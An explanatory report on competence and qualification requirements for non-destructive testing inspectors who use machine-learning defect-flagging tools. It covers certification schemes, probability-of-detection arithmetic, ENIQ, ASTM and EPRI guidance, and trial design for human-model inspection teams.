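# Competence requirements for inspectors who use machine-learning tools in safety-critical inspection

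## How inspectors are certified and what a machine-learning tool changes

Non-destructive testing (NDT) means examining a component for flaws without damaging it. The nuclear industry often calls it non-destructive examination or evaluation. Inspectors send ultrasound into the welds of reactor vessels, induce eddy currents in aircraft skins and take X-rays of pipeline joints, looking for cracks, pores and unfused seams. A wrong reading is hard to catch because the surest way to check it is to cut the part open, which destroys it.

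Industry puts much of its trust in the inspector. ISO's *Non-destructive testing* (2021), the international standard known as ISO 9712, is based on the premise that a test is only as effective as the people who perform it or are responsible for it. For this reason, an independent body or an employer certifies inspectors, formally stating that they have shown the required competence.

Some inspection companies now also run machine-learning software over the data. The software marks places that look suspicious, and in some inspections those marks determine which data the inspector looks at. The certification rules were developed before inspectors used such software. The field has only begun to work out what inspectors who use it should have to know, demonstrate and keep in practice, and the question is hard to understand without some idea of inspectors' daily work.

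### One weld, from scan to signature

Suppose an inspector is checking a weld that joins two 20 mm thick steel plates edge to edge. A written procedure specifies the equipment, the areas to scan and the limits for acceptable flaws. The inspector's main tool is a probe that sends short pulses of ultrasound into the steel at an angle, here 60°, and picks up the echoes. A screen plots the height of each echo against the distance the sound has travelled.

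Inspectors begin by checking their equipment. In the practical examination described in CSWIP's *Appendix 1 Part 1a Ultrasonic Inspector* (2026), candidates' checks include the linearity of the instrument, the point where the beam leaves the probe, and the beam's angle and spread. The angle matters because inspectors use it to calculate depth. In a 20 mm plate, a 60° beam reaches the bottom after 40 mm. If wear has reduced the true angle to 57°, the beam reaches the bottom after 36.7 mm, and an inspector who still uses the angle marked on the probe will plot the bottom 1.6 mm too high. The inspector also scans the plate beside the weld for laminations, which are flat flaws left by rolling, because they can block the angled beam before it reaches the weld.

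The inspector then collects data by sliding the probe back and forth along both sides of the weld, over a film of gel or water that carries the sound into the steel. The inspector has to judge whether the scan has covered the weld, because a dry patch under the probe produces little signal on the screen, just as defect-free metal does.

Inspectors call an echo that stands out an "indication". The word is neutral because many of these echoes come only from the shape of the weld. A crack at the root (the bottom of the weld), which must be reported, returns an echo from about 40 mm or slightly less. A normal, harmless bead of weld metal that protrudes 1 mm below the plate returns one from about 42 mm. With the worn probe, the bead's echo would appear on the screen at under 39 mm and look like a crack.

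If the indication looks real, the inspector evaluates it by identifying the type of flaw, measuring its length and depth, and checking whether it exceeds the limits. Identifying the type matters as much as measuring the flaw, since many codes reject a crack of any length but tolerate a short line of trapped slag. The signed report records these findings and anything the inspection failed to cover, such as one side that the probe couldn't reach because of a bracket. Only the inspector knows about these gaps, and if the report omits them, readers can't tell that the inspection was incomplete.

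In many plants, a motorised scanner now records the data and an analyst interprets the files later, perhaps in another building. Certification has already adapted to this division of work. TWI Certification's *Requirements for the Certification of Personnel Engaged in Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) includes a certificate for people who only interpret automated ultrasonic data, with a guide minimum of five days' training and 45 days' experience. Machine-learning tools also need recorded data, so they fit naturally into the analyst's work.

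### What a certificate demands

ISO 9712 first appeared in 1992 and incorporated its European counterpart, EN 473, in 2012. The current edition, the fifth, dates from December 2021. ISO writes the standard but does not certify inspectors; national bodies do that through schemes that follow the standard, and accreditors check those bodies. The details below come mostly from *General requirements for qualification and PCN certification of NDT personnel* (2025), from the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing (BINDT). PCN is BINDT's certification scheme, and in places it requires more than the standard does.

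Certificates come in three levels, each tied to a method such as ultrasonics and to a sector such as welds or aerospace.

| Level | What the holder may do, if the employer agrees | Minimum ultrasonic training | Minimum ultrasonic experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set up equipment, run the test, record results and classify them by written criteria, all under supervision | 8 days | 45 days |
| 2 | Choose the technique, interpret and evaluate results, write instructions, supervise others | 10 more days | 135 more days |
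| 3 | Write and validate procedures, choose methods, take full responsibility for a test facility | 5 more days | 450 days for a Level 2 holder |

A Level 1 inspector may sort results by a written rule, such as "report every echo above this height", but is not responsible for interpreting them. In the weld example above, deciding whether the echo comes from a crack or the bead is Level 2 work. Software that marks suspicious echoes does not clearly belong to either level, because it applies a fixed rule, as a Level 1 inspector would, to a question that the schemes reserve for Level 2.

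A training day lasts at least seven hours, so a candidate who goes straight to Level 2 in ultrasonics trains for at least 126 hours, with the practical part taught face to face. Earlier editions gave training in hours and experience in months. The 2021 edition gives both in days and, according to the International Committee for Non-Destructive Testing (ICNDT, 2024), requires less experience than before. Candidates may gain the experience after the examination, within two years. They must also pass a yearly test of reading very small print at 30 cm, with glasses if necessary. In addition, they must be able to tell apart the colours or shades of grey used in their method.

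The Level 2 examination has four elements. The general paper has 40 multiple-choice questions on the principles of ultrasonics, and the specific paper has 30 on its use in the chosen sector, including codes and typical flaws. In the practical element, the candidate tests specimens and reports what they contain, and an examiner grades the report against a model answer. In the last element, the candidate writes an instruction that a Level 1 inspector could follow. The pass mark is 70% for each element and each specimen, so a high mark on a written paper cannot make up for a failed specimen.

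In the practical element, a recorded dataset may replace a specimen, though every candidate must handle at least one physical specimen. Candidates work without help from software. BINDT bars them from bringing any computer into the examination, and an instrument that can store calibration details or other relevant data must have its memory cleared first. These rules are clearly meant to stop cheating, but they also mean that the certificate attests to what a person can do unaided.

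A certificate lasts five years. To renew it, a Level 2 holder either repeats the practical and instruction elements or collects 100 points, at least half of them from activities such as testing, training and research. Each day of testing earns two points, up to 95 over the five years. About 48 days of testing, plus five points for membership of a professional society, would therefore be enough if the holder also shows continued satisfactory work without significant interruption. A significant interruption is one absence of more than a year, or several that total more than two years. After ten years, Level 1 and 2 holders must take a new practical examination to recertify, but Level 3 holders may still use points.

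A certified inspector still needs written authorisation from the employer before working. The employer is responsible for the results and must provide any training on the company's own equipment and procedures. ICNDT calls the employer's responsibility a central tenet of the standard. Under the present rules, teaching an inspector to use a machine-learning tool would ordinarily count as job-specific training, and its depth would depend on the employer.

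### When the employer issues the certificate

In the United States and much of the world that works to American codes, employers often certify their own inspectors. They usually base certification on SNT-TC-1A, a recommended practice from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT) that has been in use for nearly 60 years, according to ASNT's *Leading What's Next* (2026). ASNT's *Explaining Employer-Based Certification Programs* describes how each employer adapts it into its own "written practice", changing "should" to "shall", and certifies staff to that document. No one can be certified to SNT-TC-1A itself, but ASNT has warned that training institutes still issue such certificates.

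CP-189 is stricter. It is a standard that sets minimum requirements, and according to ASNT, a contractor must meet them when a contract cites it. The Level III (American documents use Roman numerals) must hold ASNT's own certificate, so that at least one person in the system has passed an outside examination. Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) uses CP-189 as the minimum in its certification procedure and adds its own requirements.

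Employer certification lets a company that knows its products examine people on exactly the job they will do. It also creates a conflict of interest, because the company marks the examinations of inspectors it may need on site next week. Independent certification removes that conflict and remains valid from job to job, but it attests only to general competence. In practice the two overlap. ICNDT notes that an employer who works to the codes of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) must keep a written practice and set its own specific and practical examinations, even for people who already hold an ISO 9712 certificate.

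ASNT is revising SNT-TC-1A and is studying, among other things, whether hours worked are enough to show that someone can do the job. It has not yet decided anything about training or experience, and employers still use the current edition.

### Certifying a person, qualifying an inspection

Suppose a certified Level 2 inspector follows a procedure that specifies the wrong beam angle. A smooth, unfused seam along the side of the weld can reflect the beam like a mirror, so the echo doesn't return to the probe unless the beam strikes the seam nearly square on. The inspector would miss the flaw despite following the procedure correctly, and no examination of the inspector would have revealed the problem because the error is in the procedure.

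Besides certifying inspectors, safety-critical industries carry out inspection qualification, a demonstration that the whole inspection (equipment, procedure and people) can find the flaws it is meant to find. ISO 9712 covers only the people; ISO refers readers to a separate European report, CEN/TR 14748, for the tests themselves. American nuclear rules cover both in Section XI of the ASME code. According to EPRI, the electric utilities' research institute, Appendix VII sets minimum training hours, experience and written examinations for ultrasonic personnel. Appendix VIII requires a performance demonstration, which tests whether the examination finds flaws in test pieces. *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII* (Doctor, Cumblidge and colleagues, 2013) describes the earlier ultrasonic rules as highly prescriptive, that is, they specified how to carry out the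 examination.

"Qualification" can mean a person's training and experience, an employer's finding that someone is fit for a task, or proof that a whole inspection works. Here, "inspection qualification" is used only in the last sense, and "certification" applies only to people.

### Missed flaws, false calls and probability of detection

An inspection can go wrong by failing to report a real flaw (a missed flaw) or by reporting a flaw in sound material (a false call). Probability of detection (POD) is the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size and type under stated conditions.

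In a hypothetical trial, an inspector examines 200 sections of weld, of which 20 contain a crack 3 mm high and 180 are sound. The inspector reports 18 of the cracks and wrongly reports cracks in 9 of the sound sections. The estimated probability of detection (POD) for 3 mm cracks is 18/20, or 90%, and the false-call rate is 9/180, or 5%. The POD would probably be much lower for 1 mm cracks, so a POD is meaningful only for a stated flaw size.

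At those rates, an inspector checking a plant with 10,000 sections, 10 of them cracked, can expect to find nine cracks and miss one. The inspector can also expect to make about 500 false calls, which is 5% of the 9,990 sound sections, so fewer than one report in fifty points to a real crack. This share is low because real cracks are rare, as they usually are in service, even though the inspector is as accurate as before. The same arithmetic applies to anyone who reviews a long list of warnings, whether a colleague or a machine produced it.

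Small trials are also unreliable. An inspector who detects only 75% of cracks on average would still find 18 or more out of 20 about one time in eleven. The smallest trial that can show a POD of at least 90% with 95% confidence has 29 flaws, and the inspector must find all of them. An inspector whose true POD is 90% would do so less than 5% of the time (0.9 to the power 29 is 0.047).

By comparison, BINDT's certification examination for a single product sector requires at least two specimens, and the certification body must make sure that they contain something to report. The examination is a reasonable check that a person knows the craft, but it is far too small to measure a POD, and the candidate can guess in advance that there are flaws to find.

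### How a model learns to flag

In this setting, a model is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Developers collect recorded scans, often thousands, and label what each one shows, such as a crack, a root bead or nothing. The most reliable labels come from welds that were made with deliberate flaws or later cut open. Others come from an experienced inspector's reading of the data, and a model trained on those can learn the inspector's blind spots as well as the skill.

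During training, the computer repeatedly runs scans through the model, compares each output with the scan's label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, possibly millions of them, to reduce the error slightly. The developers then test the model on labelled scans they held back from training, because it may do well on the training scans only by having memorised them.

The developers then freeze the model, so that it stops learning and always gives the same output for the same data. Freezing makes it possible to qualify the model, since a demonstration in March proves little about software that kept changing until June. If the developers retrain the model on new data, the result is a new model, and the old evidence does not automatically apply to it.

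The frozen model gives each part of a scan a score, for example between 0 and 1. Where the score exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen, the software places a flag, a mark that directs the inspector to that part of the data. If the threshold is 0.5 and the echo from the root of the example weld scores 0.46, the software doesn't flag it. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would flag the echo, but also many harmless root beads. Like any inspector, the model has a POD and a false-call rate, and lowering the threshold tends to increase both.

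Certification schemes can already accommodate new technology. In December 2025, BINDT added the total focusing method, a newer way of building ultrasonic images, by asking Level 2 holders for ten more days of training. That method changes the image the inspector reads, but a machine-learning model that flags possible defects can interpret the image before the inspector does. Kinsey, president of ASNT Certification Services, identifies this as the difficulty in *Certifying the Human in the Age of the Algorithm*. He writes that present certification frameworks assume the technician is the primary interpreter of the data, whereas AI inserts a layer between the data and the decision.

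How much an unflagged echo matters depends on how the work is divided between the inspector and the model. An inspector who reads every scan may still notice an echo that the model scored 0.46 and did not flag, but one who opens only the flagged scans will never see it, and so cannot apply their certified skill in telling a crack from a bead to that weld.

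## How the work is divided between model and inspector

The same frozen model can check an inspector's finished reading, point to places in the data while the inspector reads, decide which data the inspector opens, or do the whole reading alone. These four uses come from *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), Recommended Practice 13 of the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), which writes guidance on qualifying inspections at nuclear plants. For each use, the document sets out what the model does and what a qualification has to cover. It also splits data analysis into detecting an indication, characterising it (for example, as flat like a crack or round like a pore) and sizing it. A model may do one of these tasks while the inspector does the others.

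### From second opinion to sole reader

In the most cautious arrangement, the inspector reads all the data unaided before the model analyses it. The inspector can still catch everything that an unaided reading would catch, and the model's output may then confirm a finding, expose a false call or point to something the inspector missed. Inspectors therefore need full unaided skill most of all, along with a willingness to reconsider their own findings. If an inspector reports a crack that the model does not flag, the inspector must decide whether to withdraw the report. Withdrawing a correct report makes the inspection less accurate than it would have been without the model.

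This arrangement depends on the inspector making a first judgement before seeing the software's flags, which is hard to enforce. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays. A clinic can tell readers to judge the films before they look at the marks, but the authors doubted that readers always do so, because they may be free to look early and might do so without realising it. Inspection software could withhold its flags until the inspector has signed off the first reading.

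A model can also flag areas that contain flaw-like patterns while the inspector reads the complete dataset. The model partly directs the inspector's attention, but the inspector can in principle still find any flaw in the data, and ENIQ leaves the responsibility with the inspector. The most important competence is reading the unflagged areas as carefully as they would without the model. Like the second opinion, this arrangement saves little time, because the inspector still reads everything.

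Screening saves far more reading. The inspector reads only the data the model flags, so the model alone is responsible for detecting flaws in the rest. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) notes that many applications already work broadly like this, with a model picking out regions of interest and a person making the final decision. In a 2022 field trial, EPRI ran a model on ultrasonic data from the 78 penetrations of a reactor vessel head, the openings in the steel lid that tubes pass through. The model flagged about 2% of the data, reducing the recorded scan to be read from 7 km to 141 m. EPRI's analysts reached the same results as the qualified inspection company, which had read all the data in the usual way.

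When a model is used for screening, the inspector can correct false calls but cannot find a crack that the model did not flag. Characterisation matters most. In EPRI's trial, about 56% of the flags came from the weld interface or from mechanical marks, and about 13% from noise with no identifiable cause in the tube. The inspector has to dismiss a long series of harmless echoes without dismissing the crack among them, while seeing less of the surrounding data. EPRI suggests that a procedure could require the inspector to read the data some distance to either side of each flag. Someone must separately check the quality of the whole recording, since a model may flag nothing where the probe crossed a dry patch.

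ENIQ says that in screening use the model takes over responsibility for the areas it leaves unflagged. The *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE*, from the ship classification society Lloyd's Register, leaves responsibility for the outcome with qualified personnel and organisations. The two positions can be reconciled by holding the organisations that wrote the procedure, qualified the model and chose to rely on it responsible for the unflagged areas. Software cannot be held accountable for a missed crack, and it would be unfair to blame inspectors for missing one in data that the procedure excluded from their review.

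Under the same heading, ENIQ includes software that processes the data before anyone sees them, where human reasoning or experience could not do the job. The inspector then judges the altered data, and needs to know what the processing can remove or add.

When the model works alone, it detects, locates, characterises and sizes the flaws, and ENIQ wants the qualification to cover all four tasks. No inspector reads the data from individual welds, so none can catch the model's error on a particular weld. Inspectors still need competence mostly for Level 3 work, which is setting limits on the model's use, judging the evidence for it and auditing samples of its output. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) reports that analysis without human review would need substantial further evidence and changes to regulation.

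Tunukovic et al. (2025) divide the work differently from ENIQ. In *Human machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*, they tried three levels of automation on carbon-fibre parts, ranging from tools that offer suggestions to several models that process the data at once while the operator supervises. ENIQ's scheme is more useful for setting competence requirements because it makes clear whether a person reads the unflagged data.

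ENIQ concludes that little changes for inspectors, because both conventional automated analysis and a qualified model are "versioned software in the eyes of the operator". That is a fair description of version control but a poor one of the inspector's job, which can change even when the software does not. An inspector who moves from alerting to screening with the same version of the same model can no longer find anything the model misses.

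### How many flaws the pair reports

A short formula shows what is at stake. Take a real flaw of a given size. The model flags it with probability *a*, and the inspector then reports it with probability *f*. With probability 1 − *a* the model does not flag it, and the inspector finds it anyway with probability *u*. A flaw can reach the report by only one of these routes, so the probabilities add:

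P = *a*·*f* + (1 − *a*)·*u*

Strigini and colleagues use the same relation, written for missed cancers instead of detected ones. The relation holds even if the inspector and the model do not act independently, because *f* and *u* are defined as what the inspector does after a flag and after no flag, but both are difficult to measure.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model flags 98% of cracks (*a* = 0.98) and the inspector reports 97% of the flagged ones (*f* = 0.97). If the inspector does not read the unflagged data, *u* is 0 and P is 0.98 × 0.97, or 0.951. If the inspector reads everything and finds half of the unflagged cracks, the second term adds 0.02 × 0.5, and P rises to 0.961. The table compares these results with those of an inspector who would find 90% of the cracks unaided.

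| Arrangement | Cracks reported per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 900 |
| Inspector reads only flagged data (*u* = 0) | 951 |
| Inspector reads everything and finds half of the unflagged cracks (*u* = 0.5) | 961 |
| Inspector reads everything and does as well on unflagged cracks as when working alone (*u* = 0.9) | 969 |
| Two independent readers at 0.98 and 0.90, with every correct detection kept | 998 |

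On these numbers, screening comfortably beats the unaided inspector, and reading the remaining data finds only ten more cracks in a thousand. This is a strong case for screening if the model is that good, but it weakens quickly if the model is worse. With *f* at 0.97 and *u* at 0, the model has to flag at least 92.8% of cracks to match the unaided inspector's 90%.

Measured values can fall on either side of that line. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial tool for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on mock-up welds between dissimilar metals. It found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, with 95% bounds of about 81% to 99%. Putting 92.5% into the example gives a P of 0.897 for screening, slightly worse than using no model. A newer version that arrived in June 2025 found every flaw but made more false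 calls. Even with the earlier version, fewer than half of the indications the researchers counted pointed to a real flaw, and the specimens contained far more flaws than a plant would. Raising *a* in this way may lower *f*, since the inspector has more harmless marks to reject.

The inspector's judgement of flagged data also limits how much a better model can help. In the screening example, the model fails to flag 20 cracks in a thousand, and the inspector wrongly dismisses 29 of those it flags. A model that flagged every crack would recover nearly all of the 20 but none of the 29, so P could not exceed 0.97.

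Strigini and colleagues show the same effect with invented but realistic numbers for breast screening, in which 90% of cancers are easy to find and 10% are difficult. Readers using the software miss 18.9% of all cancers. Making the software ten times less likely to miss the easy cancers lowers this only to 18.7%, because readers usually find those cancers anyway. The same improvement on the difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Even with flawless software, readers would miss 16.6%, because they wrongly clear some patients whose cancers it has marked. Past a certain point, inspectors may therefore find more cracks if money is spent on training them to judge flags than if it is spent on the model.

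### Why the pair falls short of two independent readers

The figure of 998 comes from a different calculation. If one reader misses 2% of cracks, another misses 10%, and their misses are independent, both miss the same crack with probability 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.002. If the report includes every crack that either reader finds, the probability P that a crack is reported is 0.998, or 998 in 1,000.

The second condition fails in practice because nobody knows at the time which detections are correct. An inspection company could keep all the correct ones by reporting every flag, but the report would also contain every false call. If an inspector judges the flags and wrongly dismisses 3% of the flagged cracks, the total falls from 998 to 969, even if nothing else changes.

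The model's misses and the inspector's are not independent, because some cracks are hard for both to detect. A tight crack at a bad angle returns a weak echo, and both work from that echo. Suppose one crack in ten is hard. The model misses 1% of the easy cracks and 11% of the hard ones, while the unaided inspector misses 5% of the easy cracks and 55% of the hard ones. Their average miss rates are still 2% and 10%. But out of 10,000 cracks, they would both miss the same 65 or so, nearly all of them hard, compared with 20 if their misses were independent. Strigini and colleagues express the excess as a covariance, which measures how much the two miss rates rise and fall together.

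The example also shows why *u* can differ from the inspector's unaided POD. The inspector finds 90% of all cracks but only 67.5% of the 200 that the model misses, because 110 of those 200 are hard, not because the inspector has become careless. A certificate or trial that establishes a POD of 90% over all cracks therefore overstates the share of the model's misses that the inspector will find.

Shared beliefs, like shared difficulty, make inspectors miss the same flaws. *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* (Sanquist and Harrison, 2021) describes a crack in a reactor head penetration at the Palisades plant in the United States that grew over 12 years until the penetration leaked in 2018. The crack was visible in the recorded data, but examiners had learned to look for flaws on the outer surface of the tube and discounted cracks on the inner surface. They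 also relied on earlier reports that attributed the echo to the part's shape. Three independent readers with a POD of 90% would all miss a crack only once in a thousand times, but the readings at Palisades were not independent, because each started from much the same mistake as the last.

EPRI's 2022 brief gives some reason to think a model would have helped. Its model flagged 13% of the data from a US plant, including every flawed region. Inspectors there had failed to identify, or had mischaracterised, inner-surface flaws in several successive examinations. A model that tends to miss different flaws from the inspector is worth more than its average POD suggests, and Strigini and colleagues allow for a negative covariance in that case. But a flag only prompts the inspector to re-examine the echo. An inspector who still believes that cracks cannot start there will dismiss the flag, and the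 flaw will be missed through *f* instead of *a*. A model trained on the readings of such inspectors might not flag the flaw at all.

Inspectors may also read differently once they have a model. They may skim the unflagged data or get better at spotting the model's typical errors, and either change would alter *u*. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and Strigini) investigated what happens to readers' decisions when the software's output is wrong. Neither *f* nor *u* can therefore safely be taken from an examination that the inspector sat without the tool.

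The division of work can shift within days. At the Ringhals plant in Sweden, the utility Vattenfall introduced a model in 2025 to screen reactor-head data before its analysts saw them. EPRI Journal reports that the analysts distrusted it at first and reread all the data themselves, but after several days were confident that it was missing nothing. In the second outage, the plant relied on it from the start. Vattenfall had planned for screening and had first required the model to flag every known flaw in a blind trial. That trial is much stronger evidence about *a* than a few days of agreement in service, when there may be hardly any cracks to miss. In a plant that had approved the model only for alerting, the same growth in confidence could lead analysts to use it for screening without anyone having decided that they should.

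### Whether a backup model needs qualification

ENIQ and EPRI disagree about whether qualification is needed for the most cautious use, in which a model only checks a completed human reading. ENIQ concludes that "qualification is necessary no matter how a ML model is used", because the model's results could influence the inspector even when the two analyses are meant to be independent. It acknowledges that one could see no need for qualification here, since the usual analysis still takes place. EPRI (2025) tells utilities that, after training, they need no qualification to use its technique for oversight, as a backup.

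In the arrangement EPRI intends, a qualified inspection company reads all the data and is responsible for the result. The utility's staff then use the model to select a small part of the same data and review the company's work on it, since they would seldom have time to review everything. In the field trial, EPRI's team worked in parallel with the inspection company and had no contact with its analysts except as the utility's lead specialist directed. If that separation holds, the model might help the utility find a crack that the company missed. A poor model would waste the utility's time but could not make the company's reading worse.

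The term "backup" can easily be interpreted too broadly. Among the uses that need no qualification, EPRI also lists familiarising examiners with a component by showing them flagged data from the last outage, possibly just before they inspect it again. This exposes examiners to the model's output when their reading is supposed to be independent. They would not see an old crack that the model had failed to flag, and Palisades is a warning about examiners who start from the previous inspection's results. ENIQ's objection applies to this use in full. The 2025 guide also promotes the technique as support for the independent second review that the industry requires, which could reduce the number of qualified examiners needed. A model that replaces a required reader is no longer an addition to the required inspection, so the exemption for oversight should not cover it.

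EPRI and ENIQ are also answering slightly different questions. EPRI describes what a US utility may do when it takes no credit for the model, meaning that the required inspection does not rely on it, while ENIQ recommends good practice. ENIQ's position does not always mean expensive trials. Its *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) lets the parties involved decide whether to qualify a given inspection, and allows anything from a short capability statement based on existing evidence to full trials on test pieces. A short statement would suit a backup model whose output is hidden from the first reader until that reader has finished. If the first reader sees the output sooner, the model is part of the inspection and needs evidence appropriate to that role.

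### The ASTM guide and models that keep learning

Radiographers have a separate guide, ASTM International's *Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control of the Assisted Defect Recognition* (E3327, 2021), which covers software that analyses digital X-ray images. It distinguishes assisted defect recognition, in which software helps an operator find and perhaps evaluate indications, from automated defect recognition, in which software accepts or rejects the part without an operator. The guide is written for assisted recognition. ASTM considers many of its ideas relevant to automated recognition but warns that this may need additional tests and controls.

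ENIQ sorts uses into four cases, whereas ASTM treats reliance on the software as a matter of degree, which users consider when deciding how much qualification and control they need. A tool that only calls attention to something abnormal needs a "significantly different operating point" from one whose output is required for the operator's decision. The operating point is the combination of detection rate and false-call rate that results from the chosen threshold. For screening, the formula above suggests lowering the threshold and accepting more false calls, because every crack that scores below the threshold is missed. If the inspector reads everything anyway, a higher threshold does less harm.

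ASTM also wants the test to match the intended use, including an operator if one will be involved in production. In the terms used here, the company should measure P and not only *a*. In one of the guide's examples, operators fail to evaluate an indication that the software has found. The remedy is a box beside each indication, and the operator must tick every box before the software will register the inspection as complete. This ensures a decision on every indication, but not a careful one, and it can't show that the operator looked at the rest of the image.

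Both organisations exclude models that keep learning after qualification. ASTM's guide applies to deep learning only if the developers freeze the model before qualification. ENIQ outlines an approach in which the qualified model stays frozen while a copy trains on data from new inspections. Inspectors are not allowed to use the copy's results, but the developers can incorporate what it has learned into the next version, which then goes through qualification.

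In EPRI's trial, the model repeatedly flagged a harmless feature at the end of the tubes. The team retrained it on site with three files from the previous outage, and the share of flagged data fell from about 5% to 2%. The team then checked the new version against benchmark data and used it in the same outage. They could do this because the required inspection did not depend on the model. Under EPRI's own proposal for a qualified procedure, retraining the model this way would invalidate the qualification.

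Neither document has a newer edition yet. ENIQ's 2026 methodology adds Recommended Practice 13 to its list and still cites the 2021 text, and ASTM lists the 2021 edition of E3327 in its 2026 volume. In March 2024, ASTM opened a work item, *Revision of E3327/E3327M-21 Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control* (2024), to extend the guide from radiography to digital data from all test methods. The current guide says only that some of its concepts may suit other methods, such as ultrasonics, if the purchaser of the system approves.

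## How inspectors are tested together with the tool

Only a test in which inspectors use the model can show how often they report the cracks it flags and how often they find the cracks it misses. The nuclear industry already uses a suitable kind of test, called performance demonstration, in which inspectors must find known flaws in realistic specimens before they may inspect a plant.

### Open trials and blind trials

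Doctor and colleagues write that performance demonstration replaced the prescriptive American rules for ultrasonic inspection because inspections had missed defects in piping and pressure vessels, and round-robin tests, in which several teams examine the same specimens, had confirmed that reliability had to improve. According to EPRI Journal (2026), regulators had lost so much trust in inspection that they were about to force some plants to shut down until their owners repaired or replaced the components.

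EPRI, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the owners of boiling-water reactors responded with a joint programme of ultrasonic testing and training. The NRC later decided that the whole fleet needed formal rules. It discussed a draft with the industry in October 1984, and a group of industry experts then wrote the first version of Appendix VIII of ASME's Section XI. The appendix required a performance demonstration.

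A demonstration has to show whether the procedure can reveal the flaws and whether a particular inspector can find them by following it. European practice traditionally uses a separate trial for each. In an open trial, the inspectors may study the specimens and their flaws beforehand. If they cannot pick out a crack whose position they know, the procedure is at fault. In a blind trial, they do not know where the flaws are, so the result also depends on their skill.

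*Qualification Process* (Hjern, 2022) describes how the Swedish Qualification Centre (SQC) conducts such tests. The SQC can assess the equipment, procedure and personnel separately or together. It also reviews a technical justification, a dossier of physical reasoning, modelling and experiments. The dossier must show that the flaws in the specimens represent those in the plant, and that the inspection can cope with possible flaw types missing from the specimens.

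SQC requires procedures to be unambiguous, so that everyone who follows them reaches the same conclusion. A frozen model meets this requirement better than most written instructions because it always flags the same data in the same way. But a reviewer cannot check a model's millions of learned parameters against the physics of ultrasound, as they can a written rule. ENIQ therefore expects the evidence for a model to come more from experiments than from physical reasoning, which makes the design of the trial more important.

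### ENIQ's single blind trial

For systems that use machine learning, ENIQ recommends merging the open and blind trials into one blind trial. Developers who know the specimens could train the model on them or adjust it until it flags every flaw. The model might then overfit and fail on new flaws. Keeping the trial data from the developers guards against this.

The merged trial still has to test the limits of the procedure, as an open trial would. ENIQ suggests including flaws smaller than the detection target, which is the smallest flaw size the inspection must find. The model can miss these and still pass, but the results show how much margin it has. The qualification body may require the model to detect every flaw at or above the target.

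The trial should also include the worst cases. For human inspectors, these are usually flaws that return a weak echo because of their angle or position. A model may also perform poorly on a flaw that looks obvious to a person but was rare in its training data. For example, when EPRI trained its model for reactor-head penetrations, it had real data only for axial flaws, which run along the tube, and used simulated data for circumferential flaws, which run around it. By ENIQ's reasoning, that model's trial should include real circumferential flaws even if an inspector would find them easy to detect.

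ENIQ's other reason for merging the trials is that the operator has a smaller role, so separating the procedure's performance from the operator's matters less. This reason is harder to accept, because in the earlier screening example the inspector wrongly dismissed 29 cracks in a thousand, while the model failed to flag 20. One trial can test both, but the assessors need to score the flags and the inspector's decisions separately. A single combined score would not show whether to retrain the model or the inspector. ENIQ's own flow chart keeps a blind test for human analysts as a separate step.

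The assessors should also record false calls. Sound material is far more common than flaws, so extra flags are likely to be the first sign that a model is processing unfamiliar data. EPRI saw something similar when it ran its model on data from a plant whose inspection setup was rare in the training data. The model flagged an unusually large share of the data but still caught every flawed region, so a record of detections alone would not have revealed the problem.

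### EPRI's proposed examination

In 2022, EPRI outlined how an American examination with a model might work. The applicant first rewrites the procedure to include the model and gives the frozen model to the qualification body. The examination then has four steps:

1. The data come from scans of the specimens, collected as the procedure directs, usually in the same way as today.
2. A separate computer runs the model on the recorded data and lists the regions it flags.
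3. The qualification body compares the list with the known flaws. If the model has left any flawed region within the procedure's scope unflagged, the examination ends in failure.
4. If the model has flagged them all, the candidate reads only the flagged regions and decides which contain flaws. The qualification body grades the answers by the usual limits on missed flaws and false calls.

The third step follows from the existing rule that a procedure must detect every flaw during its qualification. A candidate who sees only flagged data cannot find a flaw the model missed, so continuing after a miss would be pointless, and marking the candidate down for it would be unfair.

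A frozen model always produces the same flags from the same recorded data, so the third step tests the model only the first time the qualification body runs it on a given set of specimens. If the model passes once, it will pass for every later candidate who receives that set. Testing more candidates on the same set therefore provides more evidence about the candidates, but no further evidence about the model.

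A single result of "100% detection" can be weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a test set contains 20 flaws and the model's misses are independent. A model that misses 2% of such flaws in the long run would flag all 20 about two times in three (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67), and one that misses 10% would still do so about one time in eight. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses less than 2%, the qualification body would need to test it on 149 flaws, and the model would have to flag them all.

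EPRI therefore had good reason to test its model on more than five times the data that a procedure qualification normally uses. The model flagged every flawed region, including those with small and large circumferential and off-axis flaws. This result is encouraging, but how far it applies to new flaws depends on how much the test specimens differed from the practice specimens used in training.

The specimens contained many more flaws than a plant would, and the model flagged between 13% and 59% of their data, compared with about 2% in the field. Doing well when many flags point to real flaws does not show that a candidate would be as accurate over a long run of harmless flags. The qualification body could make the examination more like the job by adding long stretches of recorded data from sound tubes. This data costs much less than new flawed specimens, and the additional flags would make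 the false-call limit a better test.

The proposal has changed little since. Czeszumska (2025) presented the same sequence for EPRI in September 2025 in *Applying AI in the Nuclear Industry*, including the automatic failure if the model misses a flawed region. In February 2025, EPRI had said it was working on a qualification protocol and that inspection companies could already develop AI-assisted procedures for ASME qualification. By June, PNNL (2025), a US national laboratory that tests such tools for the NRC, considered machine-learning systems close to passing performance demonstrations for head penetrations.

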